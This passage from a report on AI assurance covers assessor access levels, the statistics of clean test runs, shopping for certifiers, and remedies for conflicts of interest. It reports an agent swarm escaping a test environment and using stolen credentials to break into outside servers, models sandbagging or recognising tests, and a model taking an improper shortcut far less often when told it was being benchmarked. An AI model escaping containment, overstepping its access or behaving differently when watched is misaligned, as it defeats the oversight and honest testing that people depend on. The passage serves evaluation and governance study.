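The schemes above are laws or bills. The accord that President Trump and the heads of six companies signed in September is neither. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, are the companies concerned. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it sets out for companies training and deploying frontier models:

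1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and afterwards, including whether it breaks into systems it should not touch.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

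Under the accord, the outside auditor supplements the developer's own monitoring, and a committee of directors has a specific duty to receive the results. This is close to what the Delaware court found missing in the first Boeing case. On paper, the accord does not let a developer's board substitute an auditor's visit for its own oversight.

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim for its board committee to have met. Neither the accord nor the December agreement sets a deadline for the auditors to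 finish.

The commitments are voluntary and create no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure. The consequences for its directors might be more serious. If a developer's board announced a safety committee and then never convened it, shareholders who later sued could use the announcement to show what the directors knew they should be doing.

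Deployers are not parties to the accord, and the reports it describes go to the developer's directors. In January 2027 the insurer's board may well hear from its vendor that the model's developer now has an independent safety auditor. The auditor might have been in the job for only a few weeks and have no findings yet.

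## What an assessor can find out before signing

Assessments of AI systems mostly follow the same course. The assessor and the client agree on a claim to test and on what the assessor may see. The assessor runs tests, reads documents, interviews staff and writes up the findings. The client comments on a draft, and one of them publishes some version of the result. The two sides usually settle the claim and the access before testing begins, and what the assessor can honestly sign depends heavily on both.

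### Settling the claim

Nobody can test the claim that the insurer's agent is "safe", because no particular result would count against it. An assessor can test narrower claims, and each calls for different evidence:

- The agent never pays more than the policy allows. The assessor can compare its payments with the policies.
- The agent ignores instructions hidden in repair invoices. The assessor can plant some, but only of the kinds that the assessor has thought of.
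- The vendor investigates every wrong payment within two days. The assessor needs the vendor's records, and testing the agent won't help.
- The developer does not train its models on policyholders' claims. The assessor needs access to the developer, which the vendor can't grant.

When the client is a frontier developer, many of the claims come from its safety framework, its published policy for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve of these policies for SaferAI, a nonprofit, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

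Many of the weaknesses in the companies' policies would also make those policies hard for an outsider to verify. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" about major steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard for an auditor to find that a company broke its commitment. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without attaching a measurement. They also tended to promise future safeguards, which an assessor cannot yet examine. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, so an outside assessor could not assume that anyone independent inside the company had already checked the work.

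These grades cover what companies put in writing, and a developer may do more than it promises. But an auditor hired to check a developer against its own framework, as the FRONTIER Act would require, can only check what the framework says. The auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a policy that committed the developer to very little. A company that matched the best wording already in use among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, according to Stelling and colleagues.

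### Outputs, internals and records

An assessor with access only to a system's outputs has *black-box* access. The assessor can send the claims agent a claim and see its decision, but not how the agent reached it. This can prove a fault, since one overpaid claim shows that the agent can overpay. Finding no faults in testing is much weaker evidence that none exist. The cause of the agent's behavior also often remains unclear. If the agent refuses to follow a planted instruction, the refusal may come from the model itself or from a separate filter that the vendor could loosen next month.

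Black-box tests can also be too easy to show the limits of a model's abilities. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its own hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. It still judged that the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgement also drew on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

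*White-box* access extends to a model's internals, which include its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the patterns of activity they produce as it works. *Gray-box* access covers some of these internals. An assessor who can see inside the model can look for signs that it recognises a test or is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. The methods for interpreting these signs are new, so an assessor would have to treat the signs as weaker evidence than a wrong payment.

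Records and staff interviews support claims about the company. An assessor can learn from them that an earlier version did worse in the company's own tests, that managers overrode a warning, or that a safeguard covers less of the system than the published description implies. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week review inside OpenAI that found gaps, invisible from outside, in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents.

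| Access | Claims it can support | Claims it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The system did this on these inputs; a particular fault exists | Why it did so; how it behaves on other kinds of input |
| Model internals | A good result does not appear to come from sandbagging; the model tested matches the one in use | Whether the company follows its own rules |
| Records and staff | The company ran the tests it describes; it acts on incidents | How the system behaves in situations the company never examined |

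The claims agent's vendor can show its assessor the agent's software, its instructions to the model and its log of wrong payments, but only the model's developer can give access to the model's internals. Separate assessments of the agent and the model may miss risks that arise when the two are combined. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still cause harm when a vendor connects it to payment tools and lets it work through a long series of steps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an audit of a company building on a frontier model would be fully credible only if somebody had audited the model too.

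### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published a proposal for four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much a reader must take on trust when an assessor reports on a frontier developer. Some of the group work for organisations that assess AI systems or campaign for outside verification, including METR, AIUC and Fathom, and would benefit if demand for audits grew. The levels are still useful to a sceptical reader because they specify what weaker audits cannot rule out.

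| Level | Duration | Access | Resistance to deception | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of the model, its visible reasoning, and the power to switch some filters off; a limited amount of internal information | Low: may catch mistakes, but takes much of what the company says on trust | Possible now, with early pilots complete |
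| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access, samples of logs, unredacted safety documents, past incidents, and interviews across several departments | Still limited: the auditor checks more claims directly but is less likely to catch fraud than error | Expected in early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, detailed records of computing use, and authority to examine any area of concern | Substantial: the audit addresses deliberate deception as well as error | Not yet feasible |
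| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Highest: the auditor can rule out deception that would materially change the result | Not yet feasible |

The most important division is between AAL-2 and AAL-3, and it follows the distinction financial auditors draw between error and fraud. A company that has made an honest mistake will usually hand over the documents that reveal it, but one that wants to mislead can choose which documents to hand over, or prepare a better-behaved version of the system for the test. TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP, the French implant maker, and did not uncover its fraud. An AAL-1 auditor, who relies on the company's written statements about how it trained the model, would be in a similar position.

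Brundage and colleagues surveyed current practice in December 2025 and found that most of it was below even AAL-1. They described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach it. Most evaluators had the same access as the public, and only a few received early or privileged access. Companies often updated their systems without giving outsiders a chance to reassess the risks.

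METR's work in 2026 illustrates what a well-regarded assessor now receives. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. METR called the assessment preliminary and based it primarily on Anthropic's information and its own background knowledge, supplemented by a few tests. This is roughly the access that AAL-1 describes, but for a somewhat shorter time. Some assessors are getting more than this. By November, METR had published a separate assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which used much more internal information.

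Higher levels require more money and staff time from both sides, and an insurer doesn't need AAL-4 to find out whether an agent can read a repair bill. The levels are meant for companies that develop frontier models, so the vendor's certificates don't include one. A director can still borrow from the levels by asking whether the assessor would have noticed if the vendor had been lying.

### What a clean set of tests proves

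Suppose the assessor gives the claims agent 300 test claims and the agent handles every one correctly. The agent's real failure rate may still be above zero, even though the vendor can truthfully advertise a test with no failures. A short calculation gives an upper limit on that rate.

If the agent fails on a proportion *p* of claims, its chance of handling any one claim correctly is 1 − *p*. Its chance of handling *n* claims in a row correctly is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The usual convention is to find the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

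(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *n* is large, the answer is very close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For 300 clean runs the bound is 3/300, or 1%, which means an agent that failed on 1% of claims would pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty.

An insurer might receive 10,000 claims a day after a bad storm, and a 1% failure rate would then mean 100 failures a day. The true number could be much lower, because 1% is the highest rate that is reasonably plausible given the test results, not an estimate of the actual rate. But the assessor can't certify a rate below 1% based on these tests alone.

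| Clean test runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Running 30,000 tests on software is fairly cheap, but establishing the right answer to each is expensive. The insurer's old claims can supply many of the answers, although some will be wrong because the people who settled the claims made mistakes.

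An overall bound can also hide a high failure rate on one type of claim. If one claim in fifty involves water damage, a random set of 300 will contain about six of them. Six clean results are compatible with a failure rate of almost 40% on water damage. (This figure comes from the full equation because the rule of three is too rough for such a small number.) An insurer worried about water damage would need an assessor to test several hundred such claims separately.

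The calculation also assumes that the assessor reports every attempt. An agent that fails on 1% of claims has about a 5% chance of passing one set of 300, but a vendor that tried 20 fresh sets would have a 63% chance of getting at least one clean result. A vendor may have a better reason to repeat a test, such as having fixed a fault. But if the assessor reuses the same 300 claims, a clean result mainly shows that the agent can now handle those 300. The assessor needs new claims to learn whether the repair works more widely.

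This arithmetic doesn't cover attackers. The rule of three applies when failures occur at random, but a fraudster who finds a hidden instruction that works will put it in every invoice. A thousand clean runs against known tricks give no upper bound on how often a new trick would succeed. To test for new tricks, an assessor has to employ people to look for ways to break the system, which is called red-teaming. The result depends on their skill and the time they have.

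### How well the tests resemble real claims

The upper bound applies to real claims only if the test claims are like a random sample of real claims and the agent treats test and real claims the same way. Recent results give reasons to doubt both conditions.

Benchmarks usually report how often a model is right on a single try, but the insurer needs the agent to be right every time a similar claim comes in. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants that might rename the people or rearrange the picture. The researchers ran each question six times on 18 models, then calculated how often a model would be right every time if it tried each question in a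 family four times, for 16 runs in all.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. They failed to answer reliably on about one family in seven, although each model could get at least one answer right in every family.

The models are dependable on most families and shaky on a few, so their errors cluster. This is why they get a perfect set of 16 much more often than the roughly 61% of the time expected if errors were random and each try were 97% accurate. If an assessor runs 75 claims through the agent four times each to reach 300 runs, those runs aren't independent. They may provide little more evidence about new claims than 75 runs would, for which the upper bound is 4%. An agent with clustered errors may also misjudge the same kind of photograph week after week while its overall score looks excellent.

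Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, so the failure rates they report are probably higher than an insurer would see on routine work. Individual people answered about 91% of the original questions correctly, and an insurer's human handlers presumably make mistakes too. Of the models' wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception. This seems to be the most relevant finding for the claims agent, which has to interpret photographs of damaged cars and kitchens.

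The other doubt is whether a model behaves the same way when it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. Pre-release tests of frontier models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). One common way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes out, but an assessor who looks there for signs that the model suspects a test will miss any suspicion it doesn't write down.

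A model could suspect that it is being tested and behave no differently. Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 examined the model's internal activity for links between such suspicion and its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, the audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic barely estimates how the model's behaviour changed, or whether the change made it look better or worse, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the online forum LessWrong.

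In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong contributor, peralice (2026), reports a small experiment suggesting that a model can behave much better when told it is being tested. The task offered the model an improper shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, the general-release counterpart of Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison comes from a single task chosen because it seemed likely to reveal a difference.

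Evaluation awareness probably matters little for ordinary mistakes. An agent that can't tell hail damage from an old dent will get it wrong whether or not the claim is real. It matters more for statements about conduct, such as whether the agent invents an inspection to close a file. An assessor who tests that with made-up policyholders and suspiciously round sums may learn only how the agent behaves when it recognises a test. More runs of the same kind would lower the statistical bound without making the result more relevant to real claims. Copies of genuine old claims, with the names changed, would be harder for the agent to recognise as tests.

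### Documents, interviews and the OpenAI dismissals

Tests of the system leave out most of what a company does around it, so an assessor also reads documents to learn the company's rules and interviews staff to find out whether they follow those rules. For example, the vendor's release checklist might require a full set of tests before every update, while an engineer says the team skips them when a customer is waiting. At AAL-2, auditors would compare release checklists, decision records and reports of past problems with what staff in several departments say.

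This works only if staff feel free to answer. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows that this freedom can be uncertain.

In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an AI safety group, to investigate. Two METR staff and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the work, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in late August. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, and the company invited them back twice to look at more data.

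By 1 October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said the company's investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). OpenAI later called the mishandling a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

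The researchers dispute that. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

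EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators. OpenAI has published too little about its investigation for outsiders to judge which side is right. A company does need to control what information its staff share, including security details that could help an attacker. But the case is a problem for future assessors either way. If the researchers broke clear rules about sensitive information, an assessor needs to know those rules, because they limit what any interview can reveal. If they were fired for being frank, their former colleagues will probably be less frank with assessors.

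Before the interviews, an assessor can reduce the problem through a written agreement that lists the subjects staff may discuss and bars the company from punishing them for honest answers. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson from aviation, where effective safety reporting depends on protecting the people who report. A small vendor may need such an agreement more than OpenAI does, since the assessor might interview only three engineers and their manager could easily guess who said what.

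### From findings to publication

When the work is done, the assessor writes a draft and the client reads it. This review is useful because an assessor who has spent two weeks with a system will get some facts wrong, and a draft may contain details that would help an attacker. The client can also fix faults before anyone exploits them. Government institutes in the UK and the US have found problems in frontier models before release that the developers then corrected.

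Readers of the final text can't tell whether an edit corrected a fact or softened a conclusion. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic was able to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the result. METR discloses this, and that the agreement was unpaid, at the top of the page. There is no sign that Anthropic changed any conclusion, but readers have to trust that METR refused if Anthropic tried. The FRONTIER Act's simultaneous reporting would avoid this problem for licensed verifiers.

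A certificate may also omit faults that the vendor repaired before it was published. Suppose the vendor's assessor finds that the claims agent paid the same invoice twice whenever a customer sent it in two formats. The vendor fixes the fault, and the assessor retests the agent and issues a certificate that doesn't mention it. The assessment has improved the agent, but the insurer never learns that the vendor released a payment system without checking for duplicates. Knowing that might have made the insurer wonder what else the vendor had missed.

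In their December 2025 survey of practice, Brundage and colleagues found that when developers published accounts of outside assessments, they often left out how the tests worked and sometimes didn't name the evaluators. They recommend a standard report that states the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them. The developer's directors and executives would receive the full version, and outsiders would receive a summary or a redacted copy.

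Most people may see only a one-sentence summary of a careful assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the company's tests of the model. In the executive summary, Anthropic judges the risk from automated AI research to be low and adds that external testing by METR "produced findings consistent with this assessment". That is accurate, but METR had called its work preliminary and had relied mainly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic, so some agreement with the company was to be expected. METR's longer statement appears after the summary in the same system card.

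## How the choice and payment of the assessor affect what a certificate proves

A certificate is good evidence about a system only if a worse system would probably have failed to get one. That depends on the assessor's skill, but also on who chose the assessor, who paid, and what the vendor could have done about an unfavourable result.

### How much a pass should change a director's mind

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, puts a figure on this. Call a system adequate if it is good enough for the buyer's purpose. With the vertical bar read as "given", the chance that a system is adequate once it has passed is

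P(adequate | pass) = P(pass | adequate) × P(adequate) ÷ P(pass)

where P(pass) counts the passes of both adequate and inadequate systems:

P(pass) = P(pass | adequate) × P(adequate) + P(pass | inadequate) × P(inadequate)

Suppose that 70% of the claims agents on the market are adequate, and that an assessor passes 95% of the adequate ones and 30% of the inadequate ones. Out of 1,000 agents, 700 are adequate, and 665 of those pass. The other 300 are inadequate, and 90 of those pass. Adequate agents therefore make up 665 of the 755 passes, or 88%. Seeing the certificate should raise a director's confidence that an agent is adequate from 70% to about 88%, which leaves roughly a one in eight chance that it is inadequate.

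These rates are invented, since AI assessors don't generally publish how often they pass bad systems, but the calculation shows which rate matters most. If the assessor passed every adequate agent instead of 95% of them, the answer would rise only to 89%. If it passed 10% of the inadequate agents instead of 30%, the answer would rise to 96%. A certificate's value depends mainly on how rarely the assessor passes bad systems, and a vendor with a bad system has an incentive to find an assessor that often passes them.

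A certificate is evidence that a system is adequate only if adequate systems are more likely to get one than inadequate systems. If an assessor passes all 1,000 agents, and 700 of them are adequate, the director knows only that a certified agent has a 70% chance of being adequate, which was already true without the certificate. A high failure rate doesn't guarantee a useful certificate either, because an assessor that failed half the agents at random would also leave that chance at 70%.

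### Shopping for an assessor

So far the vendor has gone to one assessor and accepted the result. In the next case, it can try up to three, stopping at the first pass, and it shows buyers only that pass. The assessors have the same error rates as before and make their mistakes independently.

| Assessor who gave the pass | Adequate agents | Inadequate agents | Share adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 665 | 90 | 88% |
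| Second, after one failure | 33 | 63 | 35% |
| Third, after two failures | 2 | 44 | 4% |
| Any of the three | 700 | 197 | 78% |

If a vendor can try up to three assessors, almost every adequate agent gets a certificate, but an inadequate agent's chance of getting one rises from 0.3 to 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. A buyer who knew that an agent had failed once before passing would put its chance of being adequate at 35%, half of what it was before any testing. A buyer who knows only that the agent passed and that the vendor could have tried three assessors would put it at 78%.

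Real assessors' mistakes are probably not independent. If all assessors ran the same tests, a second assessment would give the same result as the first, and a vendor would gain nothing by shopping around. But a vendor can also shop around before being assessed, by asking several assessors how they would treat a known weakness and hiring the most lenient, which leaves no failed assessment for a buyer to discover. With enough assessors to choose from, the vendor may find one that would pass anybody, which would again make the certificate worthless.

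If a vendor fails an assessment, repairs the fault and then passes, its certificate may deserve more trust than the table suggests. Buyers can distinguish this case from the one in the table only if they know about the earlier attempts. If the vendor had to disclose every result, and three independent assessors had all passed the agent, the chance that it was adequate would be about 99%.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

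The best evidence on how much the choice of assessor matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial with the state's environmental regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. The regulator certified the audit teams, recertified them every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

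The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half at random and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
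- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more.

Towards the end, the researchers also sent the engineers to plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

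A rough calculation allows a comparison with the claims agent. The engineers found about 56% of readings at the old-system plants within the limits, while the auditors reported about 84%. Even if the auditors passed every reading that was within the limits, they must also have passed about 65% of those that were over. An auditor's pass therefore raised the chance that a reading was within the limits from 56% to 66% at best. At the plants under the new system, a pass raised that chance from about 61% to as much as 92%.

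Auditors at those plants were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some firms audited both kinds of plants in the same season and reported more honestly at the ones they had been assigned, so the improvement didn't come from better firms signing up. Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back, but the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

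Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but that comparison wasn't randomised. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor assigned at random would still skip measurements if the fee didn't cover them, and a plant that could choose its auditor would still value one known for leniency, even with some repeat checks.

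Parts of this apply well to the claims agent. A second team can rerun the same claims on a copy of the same software, which is easier than measuring a chimney again ten days later. A verdict that a frontier model's catastrophic risk is acceptable is much harder to check, because there is no reading to compare. The Gujarat regulator punished polluters, and had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial, so honest audits had consequences. A vendor that is refused a voluntary certificate may lose only some sales.

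The auditors in Gujarat also started from a very low standard, and there is no comparable evidence that AI assessors invent results, so the trial is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

### When the wrong companies want the certificate

Vendors also decide whether to apply for a certificate. If weaker vendors are more likely to apply, fewer than 70% of applicants are adequate and every later figure falls. If only half of applicants were adequate, a vendor that passed the original assessor would have a 76% chance of being adequate instead of 88%.

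The effect was once strong enough among websites to make a certificate a bad sign. TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to promise good privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's members with other sites, using data from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked for spyware.

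Among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one. About 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy sites. A visitor who knew this would have trusted a site less after seeing the seal. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and also among sites complex enough to offer downloads or sign-up forms. Edelman repeated the main finding in a journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (2011).

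TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants told it about themselves. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Its membership also became less trustworthy over time. By SiteAdvisor's later measurements, 3.4% of the 1,554 sites on its January 2006 list were untrustworthy, compared with none of the 28 on its January 1998 list. Later applicants could benefit from the good name that reputable early members had given the seal.

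TRUSTe (2006) replied to the study that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site it certified had to make changes first. Both statements are compatible with Edelman's result, since an assessor can reject one applicant in eight and still certify a group that is worse than average. A stronger defence would have been that TRUSTe's rules did not limit how much email a site sent, so some of the sites that failed SiteAdvisor's tests may have kept every promise the seal covered. Edelman answered that ordinary visitors took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this.

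A rival seal, BBBOnLine's, required closer checks. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, which is too few to show reliably that the stricter seal was better. It was less popular with websites, with only 631 certificates issued in all, and it later closed to new applicants.

An AI vendor can't get most of the certificates in the insurer's file just by describing its own good behaviour. Business buyers can also ask to see a report, which website visitors never could. If large customers demand a certificate from every vendor, both good and bad vendors have to apply, which removes much of the selection effect. The decline over time seems the most relevant part of the TRUSTe case. The first holders of AIUC-1 include companies that buyers already trust, and their names will make the certificate look good for some years, whoever obtains it next.

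### Can licensing discipline a verifier that developers pay?

The main objection to the schemes for licensed verifiers is that AI developers would choose and pay the verifiers that assess them. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes this objection in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers. He compares the verifiers to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies issuing securities picked and paid the agencies that rated them, and a strict agency could lose the work to a more lenient one. Weil expects AI developers to shop for verifiers in the same way, so that competition between verifiers lowers standards.

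Duflo and colleagues cite some direct evidence about ratings. In 2011, the economists Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed most where the one paid by the companies seemed to have the most business at stake.

Supporters of licensed verifiers know about the problem. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes OpenAI's version of the scheme as the weakest of three because it would let developers hire their own auditor. Fathom prefers licensed evaluators with rules on conflicts of interest and financial independence. Supporters argue that a lenient verifier would risk its licence and reputation, and that verifiers would compete to develop better tests.

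Reputation works best when the people choosing a product are the ones it might harm. Supporters often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which manufacturers pay to test electrical goods. Weil replies that people buy those goods for their own homes and want safe ones, whereas much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on strangers. The claims agent falls between these two cases. The insurer loses money when the agent overpays, so it has good reason to prefer vendors with a strict certificate. But the insurer saves money when the agent wrongly refuses a claim, at least until someone complains, and the policyholder had no say in which agent the insurer bought.

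Weil also doubts that licensing can solve the problem, since catching lenient verifiers takes the expertise that government is supposed to lack. The Gujarat trial partly supports this, because auditors there misreported on a large scale even though they were licensed and could be struck off. But it also shows that a regulator can check auditors without knowing more than they do, by having someone repeat a fifth of their readings. Licensing combined with random checks could therefore work reasonably well for tests that a second team can repeat, but Weil's objection is much harder to answer for judgements about catastrophic risk.

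An unpaid assessor can still be under pressure from the developer. METR was not paid for its review of Claude Mythos 5.2, but it needed Anthropic to give it access and will presumably want access to the next model too.

### Ways to change who chooses and who pays

The main remedies act on different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The vendor can't pick a lenient assessor or drop a strict one | The assessor drawn may lack the right skills |
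| Pooled fees | The assessor's income doesn't depend on pleasing the vendor | A guaranteed fee pays for careless work too |
| Repeat checks | A second team can expose a false pass | They need a result that somebody can reproduce |
| Clearinghouse | One neutral body accredits assessors and assigns the work | Pressure on that body could affect every certificate |
| Professional standards | Assessors must be competent and disclose conflicts | The vendor can still choose and pay |
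| Mandatory insurance | Whoever judges the risk pays for misjudging it | It covers only losses that an insurer must pay and can afford |

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would select and pay the assessors in place of the AI companies. A smaller step is to make clients pay assessors before learning the result. New York's attorney general obtained a similar agreement from the credit-rating agencies in 2008. The client couldn't withhold the fee over a bad result, but it could still hire a different assessor next time.

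The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines several of the remedies. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to oversee and accredit AI auditors. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the auditors, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit. This is the AI proposal closest to the Gujarat arrangement, especially if the clearinghouse also paid for repeat checks.

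Because joining is voluntary, however, a developer that expects a bad result can stay out, and the clearinghouse may end up examining the companies that least need it. Buyers could press the others to join by treating their absence as a warning, but only if enough good companies joined first. The Federation of American Scientists also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. A federal clearinghouse would decide who audits whom, and it might face the same political pressure as those agencies.

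Stricter professional standards would be easier to introduce because they wouldn't change the market's structure. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put the country's AI assurance market at about £1 billion in 2024 and thought it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell. Its roadmap, published under a government that has since left office, favours building a profession gradually, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and an agreed description of the skills an assessor needs. An honest assessor might find it easier to resist a client's pressure if they could cite such a code, but a vendor could hire an assessor that hadn't signed it.

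Desai, whose firm sells assessments, wants more specific duties. Assessors would have to disclose their commercial relationships before starting work, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. Desai gives the example of a firm that helped design the controls it is assessing. Disclosure would let the insurer discount that firm's report. It would be less useful when the conflict is only that the vendor is the assessor's client, because almost every assessor in the file would disclose that.

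Brundage and colleagues go further and would require waiting periods when people move between AI companies and auditors, as well as standard contract terms designed to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. A useful standard term would require the client to disclose any earlier assessment that it had ended or failed, so that buyers could tell which row of the shopping table applied to them.

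Assessors could also be made to pay for their mistakes. Edelman suggested holding certifiers liable for negligence. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) considers a tougher idea from financial markets, a form of strict liability for the auditors and other gatekeepers that investors rely on. It argues that this would be inadequate for AI. One practical obstacle is that an assessment firm's assets would cover only a tiny part of the damage from a catastrophe.

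None of these remedies helps if an honest assessor is asked the wrong question. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

### Making insurers judge the risk

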